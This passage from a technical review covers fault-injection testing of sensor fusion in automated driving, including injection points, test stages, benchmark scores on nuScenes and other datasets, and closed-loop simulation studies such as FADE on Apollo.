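A tester can delete only the lead car's points from the detection list. This exercises the software that groups points into objects and tracks them, but bypasses the threshold a weak echo must pass to count as a detection. If the radar does the grouping internally, the tester again needs the supplier's help.

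The object list is the easiest place to inject a fault, since changing a distance takes a few lines of code. A fault injected there tests the fusion algorithm and everything after it but bypasses the entire radar. The tester has to keep each object's values plausible, for instance by making sure a false distance agrees with the reported speed.

### On the cable and in the power supply

Injecting faults into network messages tests the receiving computer's communication software as well as the fusion algorithm. It requires equipment that can intercept and change messages in real time, but no access to the software at either end. *Representative Dataset Generation Framework for AI-based Failure Analysis during real-time Validation* (2026) describes such a set-up, which injects faults between a control unit and the simulator that supplies its signals. The fault types include offset, drift, noise,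 delay, packet loss and a stuck value. The set-up can switch between a real control unit and a software version, so a tester can check whether the hardware changes the response.

A relay in the supply line can cut the radar's power at a chosen moment, and a switch at the connector can imitate a loose contact. Both are cheap if a radar and a bench or car are already available. They also test the radar's restart, which blanking the object list would not. A radar that loses power for 0.1 s may need far longer to start sending valid data again. If the radar and camera share a supply, cutting it tests a common-cause fault. The method is unsuitable for simulating most erroneous data, because a radar without power sends nothing.

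### Four test stages

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, define the usual stages by what is real:

| Stage | What is real | Suitable injection points |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | Nothing; the driving logic and its surroundings are both models | Object list |
| Software in the loop | The driving software | Object list; detection list or raw signal if the radar's software is included |
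| Hardware in the loop | Physical hardware, such as the control unit | Network message, power; antenna if the radar is included |
| Vehicle in the loop | The vehicle, in partly or fully virtual surroundings | Antenna, cover, network message, power |

Labels such as "hardware in the loop" don't specify which components are real and which are simulated. "Hardware in the loop" could mean a real fusion computer with simulated radar data, or a real radar in front of a target simulator, and only the second can test the radar's self-diagnosis. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore classify six components separately, as a test report should: the road and its conditions, other road users, perception, localisation, the vehicle's steering and drive, and the computer with its software.

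The hardware stage adds realistic timing. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) argue in *FaultGene* that simulation alone cannot fully capture effects such as irregular scheduling, and they connect a simulator to an embedded computer that runs the driving software on camera data. They inject late timestamps, errors in the assumed position and direction of a sensor, and flipped bits in the processors. Writing the fault scenarios by hand is slow, so they trained a language model to do it, which cut the estimated preparation time by a factor of 72.

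For the vehicle stage, Diewald and colleagues use a bench where electric motors attached to the wheel hubs imitate the resistance of the road. A traffic simulation controls both the motors and the target simulator, and the car's response feeds back into the simulation. In their published measurement, a production radar detected simulated stationary cars at the correct distances, 82 to 88 m away. They had not yet tested a driving manoeuvre on the bench.

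### ASAM's cruise control case

ASAM is an industry association that sets standards for developing and testing vehicle electronics. ASAM's *A Blueprint for New ADAS/AD Test Strategies* matches test methods to test environments, from models to the open road, and bases the safety argument on all of them together. One of its worked examples, in ASAM's *Fault Injection Testing MIL*, uses a model of adaptive cruise control that loses its distance sensor:

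| Part of the test | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Sudden loss of the distance sensor must not cause hard braking |
| Precondition | Cruise control on; the lead car reaches 40 km/h within 8 s and holds that speed; the test car follows at 40 m |
| Fault | A distance of 0 in one run, NaN ("not a number") in the other |
| Time of injection | 2 s after the lead car reaches 40 km/h; the run continues for 5 s |
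| Signals recorded | Both cars' speeds, the distance between them and the test car's acceleration |
| Expected result | No deceleration beyond the legal limit |

The two values test different weaknesses. A distance of 0 indicates an imminent collision, so software that doesn't reject it will brake hard. NaN can have the opposite effect, because in most programming languages a comparison such as "distance < 40 m" is false if the distance is NaN. The software might then never brake and might even accelerate the vehicle to its set speed. At 1 m/s², the vehicle would close the gap by 12.5 m in the remaining 5 s, and the run would still pass.

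The expected result should therefore also rule out acceleration and require a warning. To adapt the case to the motorway example, a tester would set both speeds to 30 m/s and the gap to 60 m, add a false distance of 80 m, and have the lead car brake in some runs. A suitable limit for unnecessary braking would be 5 m/s², the threshold for an emergency manoeuvre in UN Regulation 157.

Each run covers 15 s of driving, so 108 variants would take 27 minutes on a real-time bench, excluding resets. ASAM says a model can run through hundreds of faults per minute, and that errors are much cheaper to correct at this stage. But a model without a sensor can only simulate the expected effect of a sensor failure, which ASAM considers sufficient for development but not for validating the system. Here, the engineer expects a failed radar to output 0 or NaN. The real radar might instead repeat its last distance,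 which only a test with the radar would reveal.

Moving a test from one stage to the next takes some work, because the test description can easily include steps specific to one test environment. ASAM (2022) suggests writing tests with general keywords. The keyword "silence the radar" could then mean overriding a variable in the model, stopping messages on the hardware bench and opening a relay in the vehicle.

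### The fusion algorithm never receives the fault

Suppose a tester intercepts a radar message on the network and changes the distance from 60 m to 80 m. Safety-related messages usually carry protection against such changes. Under AUTOSAR's *E2E Protocol Specification*, a widely used standard for vehicle software, the sender adds control data such as a checksum and a counter. The changed distance no longer matches the checksum, so the receiver reports an error. If the car then rejects the message, the test shows that the car can handle a corrupted message, but the false distance never reaches the fusion algorithm. Lower layers of the network software discard some damaged messages before the receiver checks them.

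A fault inside the radar usually occurs before the sender calculates the checksum, so the message contains a wrong distance and a valid checksum. To reproduce this, the tester has to change the distance before the checksum is calculated or recalculate the checksum afterwards. An invalid checksum is realistic only for faults that arise after the checksum is calculated, such as interference on the cable. To reproduce a radar whose measurement has frozen but whose communication software still works, the tester has to keep advancing the message counter, because resending an old message repeats its counter, which the receiver can detect.

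An injected delay can also turn into missing data. In Yuan and Kurdahi's set-up, the software treats a frame as missing if its delay exceeds a certain tolerance. Testers should log what reaches the fusion algorithm and discard or relabel any run in which the fault that reached it wasn't the intended one.

### The test skips the radar's own diagnosis

A real radar with a failing amplifier might mark its data as doubtful after, say, half a second. A fault injected into the object list lacks this mark unless the tester adds it. The test may be harder than a real failure if the mark is missing, and easier if it is present from the first false message. Running both versions shows how much the result depends on the radar's diagnosis of its own fault, but the tester must inject a fault into the radar itself to measure how quickly it marks its data.

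The same problem arises in other parts of the car. *Qualitative Evaluation of Fault Hypotheses with Non-Intrusive Fault Injection*, by Frtunikj, Fröhlich and colleagues, tests whether a backup computer takes over when the main one fails. The main computer has two channels that check each other, and the test overwrites their stored error indicators with conflicting values. This tests the response to a reported error, but not whether the channels would detect an underlying fault.

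### The simulated radar is too clean

*A Survey on Modelling of Automotive Radar Sensors* (Magosi, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls the simplest radar models ideal. These models output a perfect list of the objects in view. If a tester removes the lead car from that list, the lane appears empty and the fusion algorithm soon drops the car's track. A real radar might still report a reflection of the car off a crash barrier, and the algorithm could attach the old track to that reflection. More detailed models include such reflections, but Magosi and colleagues still find that they differ significantly from real sensors, for example with tyre spray and signals that take several paths.

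Khatun, Liske and colleagues, in *A Simulation-Based Testing to Evaluate and Improve a Radar Sensor Performance*, show how much the choice of radar model matters. They simulated a car following another at 27 m/s, about 40 m behind, between guardrails. Both of their radar models detected the lead car at 41.4 m, but only the first also placed a ghost in the same lane, at 45.4 m. More than 75% of the first model's detections of the lead car were ghosts, whereas about half of the second model's were correct. They did not compare either model with a real radar, so it is unclear which is more realistic.

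*RadarTwin* (2026) did make such a comparison, with an indoor radar. Signals simulated for an object without the room around it were essentially uncorrelated with the real ones, or even weakly anti-correlated. Adding the room improved the match at every distance. A motorway has fewer reflecting surfaces than a room, so the effect there may be smaller, but tunnels and barriers could still cause it. Lambertenghi and colleagues write that such gaps between simulation and reality can cause false confidence, if the simulation is more benign than reality, or false alarms, if it produces failures that would not occur on the road.

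### The injection changes the timing

Software that intercepts every message also delays it. In the example, the car needs 0.55 s to detect a silent radar and brake, and the tighter limit is 0.75 s. If the injection software holds each message for 0.05 s, it could use up a quarter of the remaining 0.2 s, and the car might fail because of the test equipment.

Frtunikj and colleagues avoid this by building small test programs into each computer. These run between the system's regular processing cycles and have their own time slots, memory and network connection. No other program may use these resources, even when no test is running, because otherwise the car would behave differently on the road than in the laboratory. The method requires a system that runs on a fixed schedule, and the developer has to plan for it from the start.

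For other systems, a tester can check the injection equipment with a control run. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) compares each faulty run with a "golden run", a recording of the system without faults. A tester should make two such recordings, one without the injection equipment and one with it connected but passing all data through unchanged. If the recordings differ by more than the normal variation between runs, the equipment is affecting the result. The tester should also check the recording equipment, since *Intelligent Fault Detection and Classification Based on Hybrid Deep Learning Methods* cites a list of possible fault locations that includes the data acquisition system.

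### Matching faults to stages

A test stage can test a fault credibly once it includes the real version of whatever has to detect or handle that fault, or the model used to generate its code. The table below applies this rule to the forward radar. The pairings are judgements and depend on the access that the radar's supplier allows.

| Fault | Earliest credible stage | Stage to confirm the result |
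|---|---|---|
| No messages | Software: stop the messages | Vehicle: cut the radar's power |
| Frozen or delayed frames | Software: fixed delay, with true and false timestamps | Hardware: real computer and network |
| Wrong distance or speed | Model: change the object list | Hardware: real radar with a target simulator; a defect inside the radar to test its diagnosis |
| Misalignment | Software: turn all objects by the same angle | Vehicle: turn the radar on its mount |
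| Gain loss | Software: weaken recorded raw signals | Hardware: real radar with weakened echoes |
| Blocked cover | Hardware: real radar behind a sheet or mud | Vehicle: the same blockage on a test track |
| Interference | Software: add it to recorded raw signals | Hardware: real radar facing a second transmitter |
| Ghost object | Software: add it to the detection list | Vehicle: target simulator, then a track with guardrails |
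| One real object filtered out | Software: the radar's own code with a wrong threshold | Hardware: the same code in the radar |
| Power loss in radar and camera | Hardware: cut the shared supply | Vehicle: the same cut while driving on a test track |

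## Testing the fusion algorithm on recorded data

Some software-stage tests use recordings of real drives, so they need neither a vehicle nor a simulator. Research groups have published such recordings with labels for the position, size and type of each object. A tester runs the detector on a recording and scores its output against the labels, then removes or corrupts one sensor's data, reruns the detector on the same frames and compares the scores. Because only that sensor's data has changed, any difference between the scores is due to the fault.

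Most of the tests below use nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 scenes, each 20 s long, recorded in Boston and Singapore by a car with six cameras, a lidar and five radars. Two frames per second are labelled. The validation set, which researchers keep out of training, has 150 scenes and about 6,000 labelled frames. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera-lidar network that processes 13.4 frames a second, so one run through those frames takes under eight minutes. At that speed, testing 108 variants of a fault would take about 13 hours. Another laboratory could repeat every run on the same data.

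The frames in a recording stay the same even if the detector loses the lead car, so the test cannot show any late braking, warning or recovery that would follow. The scores also exclude computing time. With the ModalPatch module added, the four networks that Li and colleagues tested averaged 4.9 frames a second, or about 0.2 s per frame. That is more than a quarter of the 0.75 s that the example car has before it must brake.

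The traffic is also different. The validation set has only 50 minutes of driving, and *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025) describes nuScenes as focused on urban environments. nuScenes scores objects up to 50 m away, so it would leave out the lead car in the motorway example, which is 60 m away.

### Scores and retention

A detector gives each object it reports a confidence value. To calculate average precision for one type of object, such as cars, the tester goes through the reports of cars in order of confidence, highest first. Precision is the share of reports so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real cars found so far. Suppose there are four real cars and five reports, of which the first, second and fourth are correct. Precision is 1 at the first correct report, 1 at the second and 0.75 at the third. The detector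 misses the fourth car, which counts as 0. In this simplified form, average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 69%. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over all object types.

Datasets define a correct detection differently, so scores calculated under different rules are not comparable. The official nuScenes rule requires the centre of the reported object to be within a maximum distance of the labelled object's centre, and averages the results for maximum distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. Other datasets require a minimum overlap between the reported and labelled boxes, measured as their shared volume divided by their combined volume. If a 4.5 m long car is reported 1.5 m too far away, the overlap is 3/6, or 0.5.

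The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines mAP with five average errors *e*, for position, size, orientation, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked:

NDS = ½ mAP + ½ × average of (1 − *e*)

Any error above 1 counts as 1. For example, the camera-lidar network CMT has an mAP of 72.0% on the nuScenes test set and errors of 0.279, 0.235, 0.308, 0.259 and 0.112. The average of (1 − *e*) is 76.1%, so the NDS is 74.1%.

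Retention is the score with the fault divided by the score without it. It can differ greatly between NDS and mAP, because NDS measures the five errors only on objects the detector found. When Li and colleagues dropped half of each sensor's frames at random, CMT kept 69% of its NDS but only 39% of its mAP. mAP is therefore more informative when a sensor is missing.

### Losing the cameras or the lidar

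MambaFusion was trained with random sensor loss. Without cameras, it keeps 87.9% of its baseline NDS and 85.2% of its baseline mAP. Without lidar, it keeps 79.7% of its NDS and 67.3% of its mAP.

*SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) and *CrossRay3D* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also report tests on the nuScenes validation set with whole sensors removed. The table shows how much of its mAP each network kept.

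| Network | mAP with both sensors | Kept without cameras | Kept without lidar | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9% | 84% | 2% | Essl and colleagues |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4% | 96% | 30% | Essl and colleagues |
| UniBEV | 64.2% | 91% | 55% | Essl and colleagues |
| CMT | 70.1% | 86% | 0.4% | Li and colleagues |
| CrossRay3D | 70.0% | 95% | 49% | Yang and colleagues |
| MambaFusion | 74.9% | 85% | 67% | Narayanan and colleagues |

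The absolute scores of the first four networks are comparable because UniBEV scored 58.2% without cameras and 35.0% without lidar in both groups' tests. For the last two, it is safer to compare the percentages kept, partly because Narayanan and colleagues describe matching objects by overlap instead of by the official distance rule.

All six networks still work fairly well without cameras, but two of them detect almost nothing without lidar. A second sensor therefore does not guarantee redundancy. Training makes a large difference. SB-BEVFusion is a modified BEVFusion that was also trained on examples with only one sensor, and this raised its mAP without lidar from 1.1% to 20.0%. CMT, which was trained with masked camera input, tolerates the loss of the cameras but not of the lidar. Yang and colleagues report that TransFusion cannot run without lidar, and that SparseFusion cannot run if either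 sensor is missing.

Brief interruptions need a separate test. Li and colleagues dropped camera and lidar frames independently, with a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%. At 10%, CMT's mAP fell from 70.1% to 60.5%. Adding ModalPatch, which fills gaps using earlier frames, raised it to 68.0%. At 50%, ModalPatch raised mAP from 27.2% to 44.2%, but this result is hard to interpret because it mixes four conditions equally: both sensors, cameras only, lidar only and no data.

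### Corrupted data

MultiCorrupt is a benchmark that adds synthetic faults to nuScenes at three severities. Essl and colleagues used five of its fault types: missing lidar beams, fog in the camera images, motion blur, and misalignment of the sensors in space and in time. They summarise the results as mean resistance ability, which is the average retention over all *N* fault types and three severities:

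mRA = (1/3*N*) Σ (NDS with the fault / NDS on clean data)

SB-BEVFusion has a retention of 0.768, UniBEV 0.766 and BEVFusion 0.749. The order of the first two is doubtful because SB-BEVFusion's published scores for the individual faults average 0.763. A low clean score also raises a network's retention. Under corruption, UniBEV has a slightly lower average NDS than BEVFusion (52.5% against 52.7%), but it keeps a larger share of its clean score because that score is lower. A test report should therefore give both retention and the absolute score.

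The results behind the average also vary widely. SB-BEVFusion keeps 95% of its NDS under mild motion blur and 46% when the lidar loses the most beams.

For weather, the papers on MambaFusion and SARFusion both use nuScenes-C, another benchmark with synthetic corruptions. They report the same scores for older networks such as BEVFusion, so their mAP results can go in one table:

| Network | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog | Strong sunlight |
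|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 68.5% | 62.8% | 66.1% | 54.1% | 64.4% |
| RoboFusion | 69.9% | 67.1% | 67.6% | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| SARFusion | 71.1% | 64.8% | 69.7% | 69.2% | 68.3% |
| MambaFusion | 74.9% | 65.2% | 69.3% | 66.5% | 68.0% |

Zhao and colleagues found that SARFusion performed best in every condition, but they did not compare it with RoboFusion or MambaFusion. MambaFusion is clearly the best on clean data, RoboFusion in snow and SARFusion in fog, so a method's score on clean data is a poor guide to its performance in bad weather. For sensor failure, Zhao and colleagues show only that SARFusion switches to the working sensor for most objects. They give no detection scores for this case, so it is unclear how well SARFusion detects objects after the switch.

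These scores can understate the harm done by misaligned sensors. When Narayanan and colleagues turned the cameras by 1° and shifted them by 10 cm, a version of their network with a module that corrects alignment lost 3.2 points of NDS. Under the 2 m and 4 m limits, the distance rule still counts a detection as correct if it places a car 1.8 m too far to one side, even though the car may then seem to be in the wrong lane.

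### Cameras with radar

Tests with radar are closer to the example car. *Boosting Instance Awareness via Cross-View Correlation with 4D Radar and Camera* (2026) presents SIFormer, a network for a camera and an imaging radar, which also measures height. The comparison uses View-of-Delft, a dataset from the Dutch city of Delft, and gives these mAP scores:

| Network | Camera and radar | Camera only | Radar only |
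|---|---|---|---|
| LXL | 56.4% | 1.8% | 41.7% |
| SGDet3D | 59.8% | 6.9% | 20.9% |
| SIFormer | 63.3% | 17.2% | 46.2% |
| ImVoxelNet, designed for a camera alone | – | 14.2% | – |

Each fusion network's detection accuracy drops far more when it loses the radar than when it loses the camera. Without radar, LXL and SGDet3D perform worse than ImVoxelNet, so a car using either of them would do better to switch to a separate camera-only network such as ImVoxelNet. SIFormer performs only slightly better than ImVoxelNet. Losing the radar reduces SIFormer's mAP in the driving corridor, the area directly ahead of the car, from 83.1% to 34.9%.

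Paek and Kong (2025), in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, trained a network on all seven combinations of camera, lidar and imaging radar. They report better detection than earlier methods when sensors degrade or fail. Their main test uses the K-Radar dataset and scores only sedans, up to 72 m ahead and 6.4 m to either side. This area would include the lead car in the motorway example, so the test suits that example much better than nuScenes does. However, *RadarXFormer* (2026) reports that calibration errors in this version of K-Radar visibly offset the labelled boxes from the objects in the camera image. A detector can therefore lose points even when it locates a car correctly.

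The nuScenes radars are an older type that produces sparser data. In tests from *RCBEVDet++* (2024), the camera-radar network CRN lost 4.5, 11.8 and 25.0 points of mAP for cars in three cases of radar failure. RCBEVDet, which had been trained with random sensor loss, lost 0.9, 6.4 and 10.4 points in the same cases. Random errors of up to 1 m along both horizontal axes in the position of each radar point lowered CRN's score by 5.1 points and RCBEVDet's by 1.5.

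Object-level fusion can be easier to check because a tester can follow individual objects. The tracker in *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) accepts objects that only one sensor reports, so it kept following objects with the camera when the radar failed, and with the radar when the camera failed. For the same reason, a false radar object became a false person in the fused output.

### Deliberately chosen perturbations

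In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied eight image perturbations and three radar perturbations to recorded nuScenes data. They tested five camera-radar algorithms on the altered data, two that detect objects and three that estimate depth.

The image perturbations reduced accuracy much more than the radar perturbations did. Several of them lowered the mAP of CRN from 47.3% to about 35% and that of the other detector, RADIANT, from 36.3% to about 27%. In the radar tests, which started from different baselines, CRN fell from 57.5% to 53.0% at worst and RADIANT from 38.0% to 36.5%. Depth estimation was somewhat more sensitive to radar perturbations than detection was, but image perturbations still had the larger effect.

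Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the algorithms relying mainly on the images, discarding many radar points that do not match them, and giving doubtful points little weight. A small loss is therefore not necessarily a good sign, because an algorithm that barely uses its radar will tolerate a faulty one but will get little help from the radar when the camera fails. The View-of-Delft networks depend heavily on their radar and show the opposite pattern.

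These results do not show how often random faults cause harm. That depends on how often a fault occurs and how often it coincides with a situation in which it matters. Zhou and colleagues chose the type and strength of each perturbation, so their scores do not measure how common it is. If a brief radar fault occurs once in 100,000 hours and is dangerous in 1% of traffic situations, it causes danger about once in 10 million hours. An attacker who can trigger the same fault at will can wait for a dangerous situation every time. Random faults can also be worse than the ones they tested, because a common cause can affect both sensors and the study perturbed only one at a time.

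### How an average can hide the car ahead

The mAP on nuScenes gives ten object types equal weight, so traffic cones count as much as cars. MambaFusion's average precision for cars is 90.1%. If a fault made it miss every car and changed nothing else, its mAP would fall from 74.9% to 65.9%. That is 88% of its original score, a larger share than it keeps without its cameras.

The score also covers objects in all directions. When Yang and colleagues removed only the front camera, CrossRay3D's mAP was 68.5%, compared with 70.0% for the base version with all sensors. The lidar still covered the area ahead, but even if detection there had become much worse, the results for objects to the sides and behind would have limited the drop in the score.

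In an invented example of the effect over time, a 20 s scene has 40 labelled frames, each with the lead car and nine parked cars. Fault A makes the detector miss the lead car in five consecutive frames. Fault B makes it miss one parked car in every frame.

| | Fault A | Fault B |
|---|---|---|
| Cars detected | 395 of 400 (99%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| Lead car detected | 35 of 40 (88%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |
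| Longest run of frames without the lead car | 5, spanning 2 s | 0 |

Fault A has the better overall score but is far more dangerous. In the motorway example, the car can wait at most 2 s before braking.

Testers should therefore split the scores by distance, object type and position relative to the vehicle's path, and report the longest run of misses for objects in the path. Distance matters because each sensor's contribution varies with range. In a comparison by Narayanan and colleagues, BEVFusion with cameras and lidar scored 1.4 points higher than its lidar-only version within 20 m, but 7.3 points higher beyond 30 m. An average over all distances would understate how much the cameras add beyond 30 m.

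Testers should also report how many objects the detector finds at the confidence threshold the vehicle uses. Average precision depends only on the order of the confidence values. If a fault halves all of them, average precision stays the same, but a planner that discards objects with confidence below 0.5 could discard most of the cars.

In the motorway example, the car needs about 130 m to stop for a stationary obstacle, so the most useful scores are for vehicles up to that distance in its own and neighbouring lanes. None of the radar datasets above has scores at that distance. Argoverse 2, which Yang and colleagues also used, covers 150 m, but the tests on it use only cameras and lidar. A developer who wants to test the loss of a forward radar at motorway distances will probably have to record and label new drives.

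## Running the fault in a simulated drive

In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's actions change what its sensors receive next, so the test can reveal late braking, which recorded data cannot show. A simulator calculates the sensor data, the driving software responds with steering and braking commands, and the simulator moves the car and calculates the next data from its new position.

### One scenario, two runs

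The tester first defines a scenario by setting the road, the weather, the starting positions and speeds, and the behavior of the other vehicles. The driving software then completes the scenario with healthy sensors. In a second run, the tester keeps every setting and random seed the same and adds only the fault. The simulator records the position and speed of every vehicle in both runs, along with the car's commands and warnings. Finally, a test oracle, the rule that decides whether a run passed, compares the two recordings.

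The oracle has to use the simulator's true positions, because the car's own log may contain the faulty sensor's false values. The two recordings should be identical until the fault is injected. If they diverge earlier, something other than the fault differs between the runs.

In the faulty runs below, the radar overstates the gap by 20 m, so the cruise control has settled the car 40 m behind the lead car instead of 60 m. In every run, the car starts braking 0.55 s after the lead car does and brakes at 4 m/s².

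| Scenario | Healthy run | Run with the fault | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car keeps its speed | No contact | No contact, but the gap is 20 m too short | The scenario is too easy to show the danger |
| Lead car brakes at 6 m/s² | Stops 6 m behind it | Hits it at 38 km/h | The fault caused the collision |
| Another car cuts in 15 m ahead and brakes at 6 m/s² | Collision | Collision | The scenario is too hard to show the fault's effect |

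Without the healthy run, a tester would blame the fault for the collision in the third scenario. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call such a result a false rejection. They call a pass that required no reaction from the car a false acceptance. Without introducing faults, they tested eight autopilots in scenarios close to the limit of what the vehicle could handle. At intersections with yield signs, the driving programs Apollo and Autoware failed on safety in 55% and 61% of cases, respectively. Autoware also collided in some scenarios of a proposed driving-licence test for automated vehicles, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

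The manoeuvre matters just as much in the faulty run. When Yuan and Kurdahi dropped 10% of the camera frames in their hardware test, the car completed 94% of its runs when following another vehicle but only 55% when overtaking.

### Why one healthy run may not be enough

A single healthy run is sufficient only if the simulation gives the same result every time. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios in two widely used simulators, CARLA and MetaDrive, were potentially flaky, meaning that the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next. One reason is timing. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a mobile robot in which neural network computation time and message delays vary, so identical inputs can lead to different outcomes.

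*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) used enough runs to measure this background rate. A simulated car had to cross a road through gaps in the traffic. It made 8,695 runs without injected errors and 9,661 with errors in the list of vehicles it received, such as missing vehicles, false ones or outdated positions. About 1% of the runs without injected errors ended in a collision. The injected errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.1, so about a third of the collisions in the second group would have happened anyway. The multiplier ranged from 5.2 for missed vehicles to 1.8 for delays of 0.3 to 0.6 s.

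The overall figure probably understates the danger of an active error. In tests of permanent errors, the program randomly determined once, at the start of each run, whether to inject one, with a probability between 1% and 50%. As a result, more than four fifths of those runs contained no injected error.

The smallest distance to another vehicle averaged 8.6 m without injection and 7.0 m with it, but this result is harder to believe. The published sums of squares imply that the average varied by only about 0.1 m between the five injection probabilities. An error that is almost always absent should not shorten the distance nearly as much as one present half the time. Something else must have differed between the runs with and without injection, perhaps the effect of the injection software on timing. Runs with the software switched on and the probability set to zero could have settled this.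 The collision result is more convincing because it depended strongly on the probability.

### FADE: searching for harmful faults in Apollo

*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed closed-loop study of sensor faults in a fusion system. Its method, FADE, injects faults into Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu that mainly fuses camera and lidar data. FADE models 16 camera faults and eight lidar faults, each with adjustable parameters. For raindrops on the lens, these include the length, angle and transparency of the streaks.

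For each fault, FADE generates 100 scenarios on motorways, urban streets and intersections, using data from real traffic. Other road users must start within range of the car's sensors and share a stretch of road with it at some point, so they can affect its driving. Apollo first drives each scenario with healthy sensors, and FADE continues only if this run breaks no safety rule. FADE then repeats the scenario with randomly chosen versions of the fault and uses a genetic algorithm to find more harmful ones. The algorithm keeps the four most harmful versions, combines and changes their parameters, and stops when the top four have stayed the same for three generations.

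The search has two objectives. The first is the added risk, measured as the reduction in the smallest estimated time to collision:

*I* = *T*(healthy) − *T*(faulty)

The second is how far the fault moves the car from its healthy path, added up over all time steps *t*:

*L* = Σ √((*x*ₜ − *x*′ₜ)² + (*y*ₜ − *y*′ₜ)²)

Here (*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ) is the car's position with the fault and (*x*′ₜ, *y*′ₜ) its position in the healthy run. The search favours versions with high values of *I* and *L*.

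FADE records a safety violation if the healthy run was clean and the faulty car does any of the following:

- collides with something
- blocks or interrupts another road user who could proceed in the healthy run
- breaks the speed limit or runs a red light
- fails to reach the place the healthy car had reached by the end of the run

A fault counts as dangerous in a scenario if more than five of its versions cause a violation. Tian and colleagues repeated the whole experiment ten times with new scenario parameters. The averages below appear to be counts out of 100 scenarios.

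| Camera fault | Violations | Lidar fault | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mist on the lens | 0.2 | Noise from internal circuits | 51 |
| Deflection (camera turned) | 0.6 | Lost laser beams | 60.8 |
| Ice on the lens | 2.7 | Strong light | 65.7 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 | Signals from other lidars | 78.6 |
| Snow on the lens | 22.6 | Rain, snow or mud on the cover | 85.8 |
| Overexposure | 28.1 | Displacement | 90.6 |
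| Broken lens | 34.2 | Deflection (lidar turned) | 95 |

Apollo therefore tolerated a turned camera almost perfectly but hardly ever tolerated a turned lidar. Tian and colleagues attribute this difference to the sensors' roles. The lidar determines where objects are, while the camera mainly helps identify them. The fusion algorithm can thus use the lidar to correct a shifted image, but it has no equally good source of positions when the lidar is wrong.

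FADE also injects pairs of faults with a common cause. Strong light that both overexposed the camera and saturated the lidar made violations significantly more frequent, because neither sensor could compensate for the other. But misaligning both sensors caused 95.9 violations, hardly more than turning the lidar alone, which already caused close to the maximum number.

To test whether the search was worthwhile, Tian and colleagues chose fault parameters at random instead, using the same scenarios and the same number of versions. Random sampling still identified every harmful type of lidar fault, but found significantly fewer violations for each one. For camera faults, it also missed some harmful types. Random sampling could therefore be enough for a tester who only wants to know which types of lidar fault are harmful.

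The number of violations also depends on how the tester models the fault. When the researchers kept the search but used fault models from an existing benchmark, misalignment caused 52.5 violations instead of 95.9, and excess brightness caused 9.6 instead of 28.1.

### Repeating the failures with a real car

Tian and colleagues then tried to reproduce some of the violations with a real car running Apollo. They covered parts of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, turned or moved the lidar, and shone a powerful torch at both sensors. They used cardboard boxes in place of other road users. For each fault, they selected ten cases five times from those that had failed in simulation, taking one case from each repetition of the experiment each time.

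| Fault | Average share reproduced | Range over the five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Lens partly covered | 60% | 50–70% |
| Confetti on the lens | 62% | 50–70% |
| Lidar displaced | 80% | 70–90% |
| Lidar turned | 82% | 70–90% |
| Strong light on both sensors | 92% | 80–100% |

The 92% figure means that when strong light caused a violation in the simulator, it usually caused one on the test site too. These figures are not crash probabilities, because a violation need not be a crash and the researchers chose cases that had failed in simulation, after a search had made the faults as harmful as possible. The trials did not include cases that Apollo had passed in simulation, so they cannot show how often the simulator misses a real danger.

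The results support using the simulation to find problems, because 60% to 92% of the failures it predicted also occurred in the real car. That much agreement is unlikely to be chance unless the real car also failed often without a fault, and Tian and colleagues describe no matching healthy drives that would rule this out. They conclude that the effects of sensor faults are "reliable and deterministic" in the real world, which is too strong because four in ten failures with a covered lens did not recur.

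### What FADE's violations mean

FADE's rules can penalise a car for responding correctly. If the motorway car loses its radar, asks the driver to take over, gets no response and stops on the hard shoulder, it has done what UN Regulation 157 requires, but FADE records a violation because the car has not reached the healthy car's destination. If it has to stop in its lane, it also blocks traffic. The second search objective favours such stops, because a car that brakes from 30 m/s at 4 m/s² is 112.5 m behind its healthy counterpart when it comes to rest, and falls another 30 m behind every second.

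The published totals combine violations of all four rules, and Tian and colleagues leave the severity of the violations to later work. A single fault can cause violations of different severity. A shift in the camera's colour balance caused 9.4 violations. In some, Apollo mistook a green light for red and stopped, and in others it mistook yellow for green and drove through. The 95 violations for a turned lidar may include both crashes and cautious stops.

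The 95 violations are scenarios in which the search found at least six harmful versions, so they do not mean that 95% of turned lidars are dangerous. A longer search or a wider range of permitted angles makes finding six more likely. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the parameter ranges could affect the results. Their figures suggest a large effect, since rain on both sensors caused 38.7 violations, fewer than half as many as rain, snow or mud on the lidar alone.

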